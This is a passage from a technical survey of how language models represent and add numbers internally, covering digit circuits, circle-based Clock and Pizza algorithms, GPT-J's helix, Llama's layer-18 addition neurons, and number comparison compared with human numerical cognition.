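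They then swapped one group's activity between two sums. In one example, the model solved 347 + 231 = 578 while the units neurons received their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups are independent, the answer should change to 573. The table lists how often the model gave exactly the intended answer for additions when the researchers varied the second number.

| Model | Units exchanged | Tens exchanged | Hundreds exchanged |
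|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Answers in which a different digit changed became only slightly more likely, with a few exceptions. In one exception, exchanging the units in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 30.9 percentage points, but also raised that of the answer with both new units and new tens by 10.6. The groups are therefore partly separate. Together, the three groups contain about 60% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%. The criteria differ, since a neuron's activity can vary with the digits even if it has little effect on the answer.

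Baeumel and colleagues tested whether the neurons for the units digit also handle carrying. In the sum 347 + 231, they replaced these neurons' activity with their activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If the neurons also passed on the 1, the answer would be 582, and otherwise 572. Over 200 such pairs, answers without the carry gained clearly more probability. The researchers conclude that some other mechanism handles carrying.

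This result is also some evidence against the account with only a rough size and a last digit. Suppose the size stayed at about 578 and the last digit became 2. The nearest number ending in 2 is 582, which is 4 away, while 572 is 6 away. If all digit combinations are equally common, choosing the nearest number would give answers with and without the carry about equally often. The preference for 572 suggests that something kept the answer between 570 and 579. Neurons that respond to ranges with edges at round numbers could do that, but a smooth estimate of size could not.

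The mechanism also depends on the tokenizer. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, so after "347 + 231 =" it first has to produce only the 5 of 578. Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds circuit at that point, a tens circuit that mostly disappeared after a few layers, and no units circuit. They suggest that the brief tens circuit checks for a carry. A model like this doesn't need to combine a rough size with a last digit in one step, so the two-path account applies mainly to models that give the whole answer as one token.

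### A bag of rules or one code

Nikankin and colleagues regard the work on Fourier features as a partial view and argue that language models add with many unrelated rules rather than an algorithm. Baeumel and colleagues reply that the rules may be fragments of a more orderly process. They looked at the top 20 neurons per circuit and layer in Llama 3 8B and found that a neuron's rule usually matched its circuit. For example, a neuron whose rule covered results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit, and one whose rule covered even results was in the units circuit. They describe this as a small, qualitative check.

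Both accounts also describe the same final step, in which the layers add their contributions to the logits and the correct number gets the highest logit because more of these contributions raise it than any other. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 captures rough size, and one for results ending in 8 captures a remainder. Most of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe are of one of these two kinds, so their list can be read as an inventory of the neurons that turn rough size and remainders into answers.

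The word "unrelated" is the harder part of their claim to defend. Most of the remainder neurons respond to remainders after division by 10, a few to remainders after division by 2 or 5, and none to remainders after division by 3 or 7. There would be little reason to expect this pattern if the rules were an arbitrary collection. Decimal notation is an obvious common cause, and the number vectors have the same periods.

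Other findings support the bag-of-heuristics account. A single procedure for adding and subtracting should reuse much of the same machinery, since subtracting 68 is the same as adding −68. But in the digit circuits that Baeumel and colleagues studied, the two operations shared only 9% to 20% of the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. Individual neurons are also unreliable. For example, one may respond to most prompts with an even first number but stay inactive on 226 − 68. So even if the number vectors share one orderly code, the neurons that read it do not form an orderly procedure.

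Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. More neurons matched the prompts it got wrong, but together those neurons added slightly less to the logit of the right answer. One would expect this pattern if the neurons read a common but imprecise code, whereas a model that relied on a bag of memorized rules might fail on prompts that too few rules cover. However, the difference was small and the sample was only 100 prompts.

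## Adding numbers by rotating circles

If the neurons that add 15 and 93 read a common code, the model has to turn the codes for those two numbers into the code for 108. It can simply add their positions on the line, but on a circle it has to rotate one point by the angle of the other. Neel Nanda and colleagues described this rotation method in a small transformer in 2023, and Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named it the Clock algorithm later that year. Kantamneni and Tegmark then proposed that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B also use it to add.

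### The Clock algorithm

Nanda's transformer learned modular addition, where sums wrap around to 0 at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which builds on this experiment, notes that the model trained on only 30% of the possible pairs and eventually got the other 70% right, so it had not just memorized answers. The model gave each number an angle on each of several circles and added the angles.

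On a circle of period T, the number a sits at 360·a/T degrees. The table shows 6 + 8, an example Goodfire also uses, with whole turns removed from the angles of 6 and 8.

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 4 |

The remainders match those of 14. On the circle of period 100, 6 is at 21.6 degrees and 8 is at 28.8 degrees. These angles add up to 50.4 degrees, the angle of 14, so the method has no separate step for carrying a 1 into the tens place.

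A network stores the coordinates of each point rather than its angle. To rotate a point, it has to calculate the new coordinates from the old ones. If A and B are the angles of a and b, then

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

On the circle with period 10, 6 has a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of −0.588, and 8 has a cosine of 0.309 and a sine of −0.951. The angle-addition formulas give a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588 for their sum, which is the point at 144 degrees that represents numbers ending in 4.

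The last step compares this point with every possible answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) sets out the calculation for a small transformer that learned modular multiplication by a similar method. The unembedding vector for a candidate c contains the cosine and sine of c's own angle on each circle, so the logit of c is approximately

logit(c) ≈ Σ w_T cos(2π(a + b − c)/T)

where w_T is the strength of the circle with period T. Apart from these weights, it is the score that the grid-cell decoder uses. With equal weights of 1 and the periods 2, 5 and 10, the candidate 14 scores 3, while 12 and 16 score 0.5 and 13 and 15 score 0.12. On the period-10 circle alone, 13 and 15 would get 81% of the score of 14. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness of a single circle, which a network can make up for by using several. But 4, 24 and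 114 also score 3, so the small circles leave the size of the answer open.

These formulas are difficult for a network because they multiply a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b. Attention adds the vectors of a and b when it copies both to the same position, but adding them does not rotate anything. On the period-10 circle, the points for 6 and 8 add up to a vector at 252 degrees, the angle of their average, 7. The model would then have to double that angle to reach the angle of 14.

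Some small transformers use a method of this kind, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza algorithm. It fails on a single circle when the two numbers sit at opposite points. For example, the points for 3 and 8 add up to zero, which leaves no angle to double. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarizes the literature as claiming that transformers with ordinary, learnable attention learn the Clock, while those with constant attention weights learn the Pizza. Even tiny models can therefore add on circles in more than one way, so finding circles in a large model doesn't show which way it uses.

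### GPT-J's addition circuit

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it solves "a+b=" in four steps. It represents a and b as helices at their own positions. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b from these copies. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

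To test this, they patched fitted vectors into the last token, as they had for the first number. They fitted the vectors with the helix for a, b, or a + b, or with combinations of these. At some layers, the nine functions of a + b alone did better than 27 principal components of the real vector. PCA is a fairly weak baseline here, because the directions in which the vectors vary most may not be the ones that carry the answer.

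They also patched one layer or attention head at a time and measured its total and direct effects. The total effect is the usual patching score, the rise in the logit of the correct answer. The direct effect counts only what the component itself adds to the logits, excluding its influence through later layers. A component with a large total effect and a small direct effect mostly supplies information that later layers use, while one with a large direct effect adds the answer to the logits itself.

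GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching just 17 of them achieved 80% of the effect of patching all of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 20 and sorted them into types:

- Eleven heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Nine are in layers 9 to 14, and the others are in layers 16 and 18.
- Five heads, four of them in layers 24 to 26, take the helix for a + b from earlier MLPs and write it to the logits.
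- Four heads in layers 15 to 18 do some of both, so they may help to build the sum.

When they replaced each head's output with the helices for its type, they kept almost 80% of the effect of the 20 real heads.

The MLPs matter more. Eleven of the 28 MLPs, those in layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25, were enough to produce 95% of the effect of all of them. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for a + b fits the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of the MLPs' effect on the logits is indirect. From layer 19, the fit gets worse and a larger share of each MLP's effect on the logits is direct.

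Kantamneni and Tegmark then estimated the effect of individual neurons from gradients. They kept the top 1%, which is 4,587 neurons, and set the others to their average values. The model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. For each of these neurons, they fitted its input on the prompt a + b, before the neuron's nonlinear function, with

N(a, b) = Σ_t [ c_t·t + Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ]

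The outer sum runs over t = a, b and a + b, and the inner sum over the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The coefficients c give the strength of each term, and d shifts each wave along the number line. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with these formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance. In the MLPs up to layer 18, most of the wave terms depended on a and b separately. From layer 19 on, more of them depended on a + b, which fits the proposal that the earlier layers build the sum and the later ones read it.

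The formula is less informative about size. Its three linear terms are c_a·a, c_b·b and c_{a+b}·(a + b). The last is a combination of the other two, so fitting the formula cannot show whether a neuron reads the size of the sum or the sizes of the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated the shares from the wave terms alone, so their evidence for two stages applies only to the circles.

The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J receive the helices for a and b and produce the helix for a + b, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplications that would combine the first two into the third. They suggest that GPT-J uses the trigonometric identities and note that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate this step either. They show that GPT-J goes from two sets of circles to a third, but a model that looked up pairs of digits and then placed the result on the circle would have the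 same inputs and outputs.

Llama-3.1-8B fits the account less well. The helix for the first number worked, but the helix for a + b had a smaller effect than in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's more complex MLPs are the reason, and they think the model likely uses a modified algorithm. Some of the difference could also arise because their formula has no circles for periods 20 and 50.

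### Sums, months, weekdays and hours in Llama's layer 18

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for where it adds numbers. They tested it on plain sums and on questions about weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and months, such as "What is six months after August?" They found that Llama answers the month question by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February, rather than by moving six steps around a circle of twelve months.

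They located the addition with distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions in a vector carry a chosen piece of information, such as the starting month. The researcher fixes the number of directions, and the method looks for a matrix R whose columns are that many perpendicular unit vectors. If h_o is the model's vector for one prompt and h_c its vector for another, the patched vector is

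h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

which exchanges only the part of the vector that lies along those directions. Training leaves the model frozen and adjusts R until the model answers as if only the starting month had changed. For example, if the starting month of "six months after October" goes into "two months after April", the answer should become December.

Just before the MLP of layer 18, at the last token, exchanging either the starting point or the number to add worked on 93% to 99% of test pairs in all three kinds of cyclic question. Just after that MLP, these exchanges mostly stopped working, but exchanging the answer worked in 85% of cases for months and 94% to 98% for the other tasks, including plain sums. Much of the combining of the inputs therefore happens in the MLP of layer 18. For plain sums, exchanging one of the two numbers before the MLP worked only 62% to 64% of the time, so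 the model may have partly combined them already.

The method searches for directions that produce the desired answer, so it could find some that the model does not normally use. Patching between tasks is a stricter test. When Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. For months, these patches succeeded about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching, and they succeeded at least 40% of the time on all three cyclic tasks. Patching the vector from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14. More than 60% of the patches from months gave the expected sum or a number exactly 100 higher, and none made the model name a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them gave different numbers, so layer 18 holds the sum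 before the model has subtracted 12.

The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was higher. If it were adding on a circle of twelve months, finding the month four months after November would be no harder than finding the month four months after January.

The numbering of weekdays was less consistent. In patches from weekdays to addition, the model behaved as if Monday were 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand the numbering, but the two results are compatible. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 share a point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, the only ones the researchers steered for weekdays.

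### Steering with enlarged circles

Feucht and colleagues next tested whether the circles affect the answer. Using the directions that their probes had learned from plain sums, they moved the point on each circle at layer 18 to the angle of a new sum. On the question "four months after March", for example, moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average in all four tasks, although the probes had not been trained on months, weekdays or hours.

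Steering worked only after the researchers had also enlarged each circle to ten times the radius they measured in the original run. Even then, it largely failed on "Three months after January", though it worked well for most targets on "Seven months after January". The researchers conclude that the circles at layer 18 may not fully override what later layers compute, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. A vector with circles ten times their usual size is far from anything the model normally produces. The experiment therefore shows that later layers can read a sum from these directions, but it doesn't show that the circles determine the answer at their natural size.

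### Twenty-eight neurons

The evidence from neurons does not depend on enlarged circles. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of the output of each neuron in the layer-18 MLP lies along the directions that hold the sum, and chose a cutoff by eye. The cutoff left 28 neurons for plain sums, about 0.2% of the MLP. All the neurons they found for the cyclic tasks are among these 28, except one for hours.

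The table shows accuracy with the full model, with all but the 28 neurons in that MLP set to zero, and with only those 28 set to zero. In the cyclic questions, the number to add is at most one full cycle, which is 12 for months.

| Task | Full model | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
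| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Sums of 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of what layer 18's MLP contributes. But all the other layers were running normally in these tests, and without the 28 neurons the model still did far better than chance, so other parts of the model must be able to add to some extent.

The 28 neurons fall into six groups, according to whether their activity rises and falls with the sum at a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each group writes to the circle with the same period, in directions at right angles to those of the other groups. A single neuron can write only along one fixed line, forwards or backwards, so the neurons in a group must combine their outputs to point at any position on the circle. On "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points roughly at 2, the remainder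 of 22 after division by 5.

Llama's neurons are also better suited to the missing multiplication than GPT-J's. In a gated MLP like Llama's, the output of one neuron is

SiLU(g·h)·(u·h)·d

The vectors g and u each read a value from the residual stream h, SiLU is a smooth function that mostly blocks negative values, and d is the direction in which the neuron writes. Because the neuron multiplies its two readings, it could take one from a and the other from b. A single product would still not be enough, as

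cos A cos B = ½cos(A + B) + ½cos(A − B)

and the second half depends on the difference between the two numbers. Subtracting sin A sin B cancels that half, so a model that follows the identity needs several neurons per circle.

In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one input through g and the other through u. In neuron 8887, for example, g responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, and u responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. This resembles the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark were looking for, but it also resembles a small lookup rule that covers one combination of remainders. On plain sums, the simplest case, all 28 neurons read both numbers through both vectors, so the multiplication is still hard to see.

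### The size of the sum

Llama gets 97% of the sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 right, even though 14 and 114 fall at the same point on all six circles. It must therefore use something other than the circles to determine whether the answer is above or below 100.

Patches from cyclic questions into addition lack that information. The vector from "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes made 114 the more likely of the two. Feucht and colleagues call this a "+100 echo" and also found it for weekdays and hours. They suggest that the model never needs a hundreds place for these questions because the sums are small.

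They connect this to long periods, which seem to matter less in the cyclic tasks. The directions that hold the sum overlap with the period-100 circle only for plain addition. For months and weekdays, the clearest overlap is with periods of 10 or less, probably because the sums reach only 36 for months and 21 for weekdays. But a missing period-100 circle would not explain the echo, since that circle cannot separate 14 from 114. If the vector held only the short periods, the model should also confuse 14 with 24 and 34. The echo at 100 suggests that the month vector does carry some information about size, but not enough to determine the hundreds digit.

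A line would suit this job because even one as blurred as GPT-J's is easily precise enough to tell 14 from 114. The model could also add two positions on the line by copying them to the same place, without multiplying anything. A wave with a period of 200 or more could do the job too, and existing tests do not distinguish the two.

Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with and without its line, but their results do not show whether the line matters for addition. Patching in the real vector of the first number raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34. Patching in the full helix raised it by 7.21, and patching in the four circles without the line raised it by 6.83. The first number only goes up to 99, so the period-100 circle can substitute for the line in this comparison. The sum goes up to 198, almost twice around that circle, so the same comparison on the sum's vector would be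 a better test of the line.

Their other results are open to both readings. A period of 200 was surprisingly common in the patterns of answers that GPT-J's neurons promote, and they suggest that it separates answers below 100 from those above. But with 199 possible answers, that is the longest period in the spectrum, where a straight line also has most of its power. In Llama, the probes of Feucht and colleagues found sharp signals at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. Beyond that the signal was strong but spread over many periods, and they chose 50 and 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. A smooth scale for size would also produce this spread. They also think they missed some neurons with long periods, because with only the 28 neurons active, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers.

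Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high, so most had the right last digit but the wrong size. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model fails to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They take this to rule out carrying errors, which is a strong conclusion from a test that only found no significant difference. Still, an algorithm that rotates circles should have no carrying step.

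The straight line of best fit through the logits of all the possible answers to a sum nearly always sloped downwards, so smaller numbers tend to get slightly higher logits. Answers that are off by 10 already score almost as high as the right one, so this small slope can be enough to make the model give an answer that is 10 too low.

### Attention or MLPs

In GPT-J and Llama, attention mostly brings the two numbers together and MLPs add them. Zhou and colleagues came to a different conclusion for GPT-2 XL. When they filtered the waves out of each layer's output, the results suggested that attention works out the exact digits and MLPs estimate the size of the sum.

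The three studies used different models, and only Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, training GPT-2 XL on 27,400 addition questions for 50 epochs before analysing it. Fine-tuning may have made the attention layers contribute more to the exact calculation. This is plausible because *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that attention and the MLP carry out the trigonometric identities together in small transformers that learn the Clock algorithm.

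The studies also measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured what each layer contributes to the number logits, not where the model computed it. For example, the five late attention heads in GPT-J copy the helix for a + b from earlier MLPs to the logits, so by this measure they would seem to work out the last digit. Heads that copy the helices for a and b could also seem to do so, because those helices have periods of 2, 5 and 10 too. If the unembedding matrix turns part of such a copy into a wave over the number tokens, the filter removes the digits of a and b before any MLP can add them, and accuracy would fall even though attention had calculated nothing.

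Copying probably does not explain everything Zhou and colleagues saw. In their example of 15 + 93, the attention output in layer 40 favoured numbers with the same remainders as the sum, 108, rather than those of 15 or 93. Late heads that pass on a finished sum would explain this. But in GPT-J the MLPs also had most of the direct effect on the logits, so the two models would still differ if the same quantity were measured in both.

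Other work mostly suggests that the MLPs do the adding. In *Assign and Add* (2026), probes on a small transformer that learned modular addition could predict its answer only after the second layer's MLP. Baeumel and colleagues found that a few attention layers in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 bring in the information about the numbers. They then searched for addition neurons only in the MLPs that follow, so their circuits are not independent evidence that attention does none of the adding.

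Tracing where the late attention layers of the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL get the remainders of the sum would show whether these layers compute the remainders or copy them from earlier MLPs.

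## Which tasks rely on size and which on remainders

An exact sum such as 15 + 93 requires both rough size and remainders, but other tasks require only one of them. To tell whether 108 is larger than 60, a model needs only their rough sizes, and to tell whether 108 is even, it needs only one remainder. Researchers can check whether models work this way by giving them only the rough size or only the remainders. They have done so for a few tasks, mostly one task and one model at a time.

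### Six tasks in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested addition and five other tasks in GPT-J. In each test, they patched in either the real vector for a number a or one of four approximations of it:

- its first nine principal components (PCA)
- the full helix
- the four circles without the line
- a polynomial, which combines a, a², a³ and so on up to a⁹

The polynomial comes closest to encoding only size. A ninth-degree polynomial can change direction at most eight times, while a wave of period 10 does so about 20 times between 0 and 99. The polynomial can therefore follow a gradual curve but not the last digit.

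The scores in the table are recovered logit differences. Each score is the increase in the right answer's logit at the layer where that increase is largest. An increase of 7.21 makes the right answer about 1,350 times as likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same, and an increase of 3.09 makes it about 22 times as likely.

| Task | Polynomial | Circles only | Helix | PCA | Real vector |
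|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 3.09 | 6.83 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 2.93 | 6.52 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 4.84 | 4.85 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| x − a = 0, solve for x | 2.98 | 4.34 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

The polynomial recovers less than 40% of the real vector's effect on addition and subtraction, while the helix recovers 86% on addition and 95% on subtraction. So GPT-J needs more than a gradual scale for these tasks, and the short circles provide most of what the polynomial misses.

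On division, the polynomial does exactly as well as the helix. Rough size is often enough, because every number from 35 to 39 gives 7 when divided by 5 and rounded down. An estimate that is off by one in either direction still gives the right answer for 36, 37 and 38. Surprisingly, the circles don't help at the edges of these blocks of five, even though the period-5 circle marks where each block begins. GPT-J got 97.8% of these questions right, so it must locate the edges somehow, perhaps from information that PCA keeps and the helix lacks.

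On multiplication by 1.5, the helix is only slightly better than the polynomial, although the task calls for an exact answer. This may be a weakness of the helix formula. The answer's last digit repeats every 20 values of a rather than every 10, since 8 × 1.5 is 12 but 18 × 1.5 is 27. The helix has no circle of period 20, although Feucht and colleagues recovered that period from sums in Llama-3.1-8B. The helix's period-100 circle contains the same information, but in a form that is harder to read.

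Parity should be the clearest case of a task that relies on remainders, but the table is not enough to show that it does. The total effect is about one logit, and the polynomial recovers most of it, even though a ninth-degree polynomial can capture less than 1% of an even-odd pattern. Any patch overwrites the parity of the corrupted number, which could by itself raise the logit of the right answer and may account for much of the score.

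GPT-J is 95.6% accurate on parity, but models can fail on other remainders. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, none of which matches a period in its number code.

The structure that the helix leaves out matters most in division, multiplication and the equation, the three tasks where PCA beats it. The equation only requires the model to copy a, which needs no arithmetic. GPT-J may do this partly with features that identify the number without encoding its size or remainders.

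The table shows more clearly which tasks need short circles than which need size, because every approximation includes size in some form. The version without the line keeps the period-100 circle, and removing the line worsens the result by at most 0.53 on any task. An approximation with only the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 would have been more informative. Kantamneni and Tegmark also deleted the helix's directions from the vector, which harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole vector. This suggests that GPT-J needs the helix for addition, but they deleted the line and the circles together and did not report this test on the other five tasks.

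Other models may rely less on circles, even for addition. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 12B on sums and differences between 0 and 99. It used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions that control the answer, then tested only the 11 closest to Fourier waves. These 11 recovered 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B.

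Like Gemma 2, this model writes one digit at a time, starting with the 5 of 52 for 17 + 35. That digit depends mostly on size. The model writes the 2 at the next step but has already computed it. Thirteen of the 22 dimensions don't affect the output layer's choice of the next digit. When Juan and colleagues swapped these 13 between two answers with the same first digit, the first digit stayed the same and the second changed to the intended one in 77.6% of cases. They measured all this at layer 43 of 48, shortly before the model writes its answer, so waves might matter more in earlier layers.

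### Choosing the larger number

Rough size should be most useful for comparison. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two two-digit numbers. The number vectors lie along a curve, but the model mostly uses a single direction for each number, along which the position reflects its size. One attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream adds the two:

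x = v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂, which can be nonlinear, convert each number into a position along its direction. A line in the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂ separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is larger.

The model compares the numbers in two stages. Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 compare them within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into one answer. Moving the vector around the plane changed the model's choice as this account predicts. When the researchers held 12 of the comparison neurons fixed, patches in the plane had much less effect.

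Rough size is enough for the model to work out which position in the prompt holds the larger number, and it then copies the exact digits from that position. Patching vectors from a comparison of 60 and 10 into a comparison of 3 and 10 made the model answer 3, not 60.

However, the two numbers always had different first digits. The researchers needed this condition so that the effect of a patch would show in the first digit of the answer. It excludes only about a tenth of all two-digit pairs, but the last digit matters only for those pairs, such as 37 and 38. Llama 3 8B made few mistakes on such pairs in Levy and Geva's test, far fewer than a rough size would allow, so models probably use the digits to compare them. Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to comparison and note that addition may use the more complex geometry.

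### When two numbers are close

A model that compares only rough sizes should make most of its errors on numbers that are close together. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found this pattern in a linear probe for size. They asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In Mistral-7B, the probe recovered the logarithm of a number with a median error of about 2.3% of the number's value on artificial questions and 19% in scientific papers. Across the models they probed, comparing the two recovered sizes became less reliable when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance when they were within about 15% of each other.

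The researchers also trained a classifier on the vector at the end of the question to tell which number was larger. It was at least 93.5% accurate in all seven open models, and in four of them it was much more accurate on close pairs than comparing the recovered sizes. These four models must therefore contain more precise information than the size probe could recover, possibly from the digits.

The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, but when the notations differed, their own answers were only 50% to 70% correct. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever its value. A probe can therefore find an accurate comparison that the model does not use in its answer. Yuchi and colleagues stress that their probes show only what the vectors contain.

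There is some evidence that improving the internal comparison helps. Ordinary fine-tuning on these questions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%, and training the vectors to support the classifier as well raised it to 94.8%, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse with the extra training. Because the training changed the model's weights, the improvement could have come from something other than a better representation of size.

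Measurement units make rough comparison harder. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models were accurate when the lengths differed greatly but much less accurate when the lengths were nearly equal.

When the models compared lengths in different units, their preferences mostly followed two separate cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, rather than the lengths converted to a common unit. Between 110 cm and 1.2 m, for example, the larger number favours 110 cm and the larger unit favours 1.2 m. For Qwen3-4B-Base, on metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the actual difference in length explained 2% of the variation in the model's preference, while the two cues alone explained 76%.

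Sasaki and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to find directions for the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. Patching these directions changed the model's choice more reliably than patching directions for the two converted lengths. This is causal evidence that the models use rough cues. But all the patched variables describe the sizes of numbers and units, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models also use remainders.

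Errors on close numbers can also have other causes. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model only on artificial sequences, with no real language, and then put examples of number tasks in its prompt. After 8,192 examples, it chose the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, but 68% of the time when their ratio was 14 to 15. Its accuracy at judging whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third number fell from 93% to 62% as the sum and the third number became closer, although those two always had the same number of digits.

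They measured only the model's answers, and a model that doesn't represent size could produce this pattern. If it mostly compared first digits, it would make more errors as the ratio approached 1, because a three-digit number and its double never have the same first digit, while 700 and 750 do. The model they tested also learned to count upwards exactly, including carries such as 199 to 200, so it was not limited to approximate answers.

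### Approximate and exact number systems in people

Psychologists divide human number skills in a similar way. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) describes an evolutionarily old approximate number system for estimating quantities and a symbolic system, acquired through culture, for exact calculation. People compare 1 and 9 faster than 1 and 2, and 1 and 2 faster than 8 and 9. Both effects suggest a mental number line on which larger numbers are closer together. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich point out that preschool children can compare quantities and add them approximately before they learn exact sums.

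Hu and colleagues looked for the same effects in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics. They put the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and other topics, and used the similarity between two number vectors as a stand-in for the time a person needs to compare the two numbers. In nearly all the tasks they checked, similarity fell as the distance and the ratio between the numbers grew. The extra crowding among larger numbers was less consistent. In the model trained further on mathematics, it appeared in sentences about larger numbers but not in those about smaller ones.

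They also found that the direction for parity in the mathematical model is 88.8 degrees from the direction for size. A model could therefore read parity with little interference from size, which matches the nearly perpendicular circles and line in GPT-J. But the angle is weak evidence that the model learned to separate the two. Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular.

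The direction for primality is less separate from the direction for size, at 68.8 degrees, probably in part because of the numbers chosen. From 1 to 9, the primes average 4.25 and the composite numbers 6.75, so a direction from the primes to the composites also points towards larger numbers. The odd and even numbers in this range both average 5.

People and models are most alike in how they handle approximate size. Close numbers are harder to compare for both people and many models, and the logarithmic distances in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* resemble a compressed number line. Matching two systems in people with two parts of a vector is only an analogy. The human approximate system also works on quantities without numerals, such as sets of dots, while these models received numerals or number words. Similarity between vectors is also a different measure from reaction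 time.

People's symbolic number system is a poor match for the circles that represent remainders in a model. A person adding on paper carries from one column to the next, whereas a model that rotates circles has no separate carrying step. In people, the two systems rely on partly different areas of the brain, while GPT-J stores size and remainders in the same vector at the same position. Nobody has shown that damaging one of these in the model leaves tasks that depend on the other intact.

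### Removing each part in turn

The evidence from Hu and colleagues is all correlational. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) shows why that matters in models that had to report a count. In the second half of the network, probes could identify the last digit of the count 33% to 85% of the time, compared with at most 22% for a control with shuffled labels. The researchers then rotated the period-10 pattern by the angle for one to nine extra counts. This changed the answer in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never in line with the rotation. The direction for the size of the count was also only a correlate. Among the periodic and digit features, the only exception they report is a set of digit directions in Gemma 4 26B.

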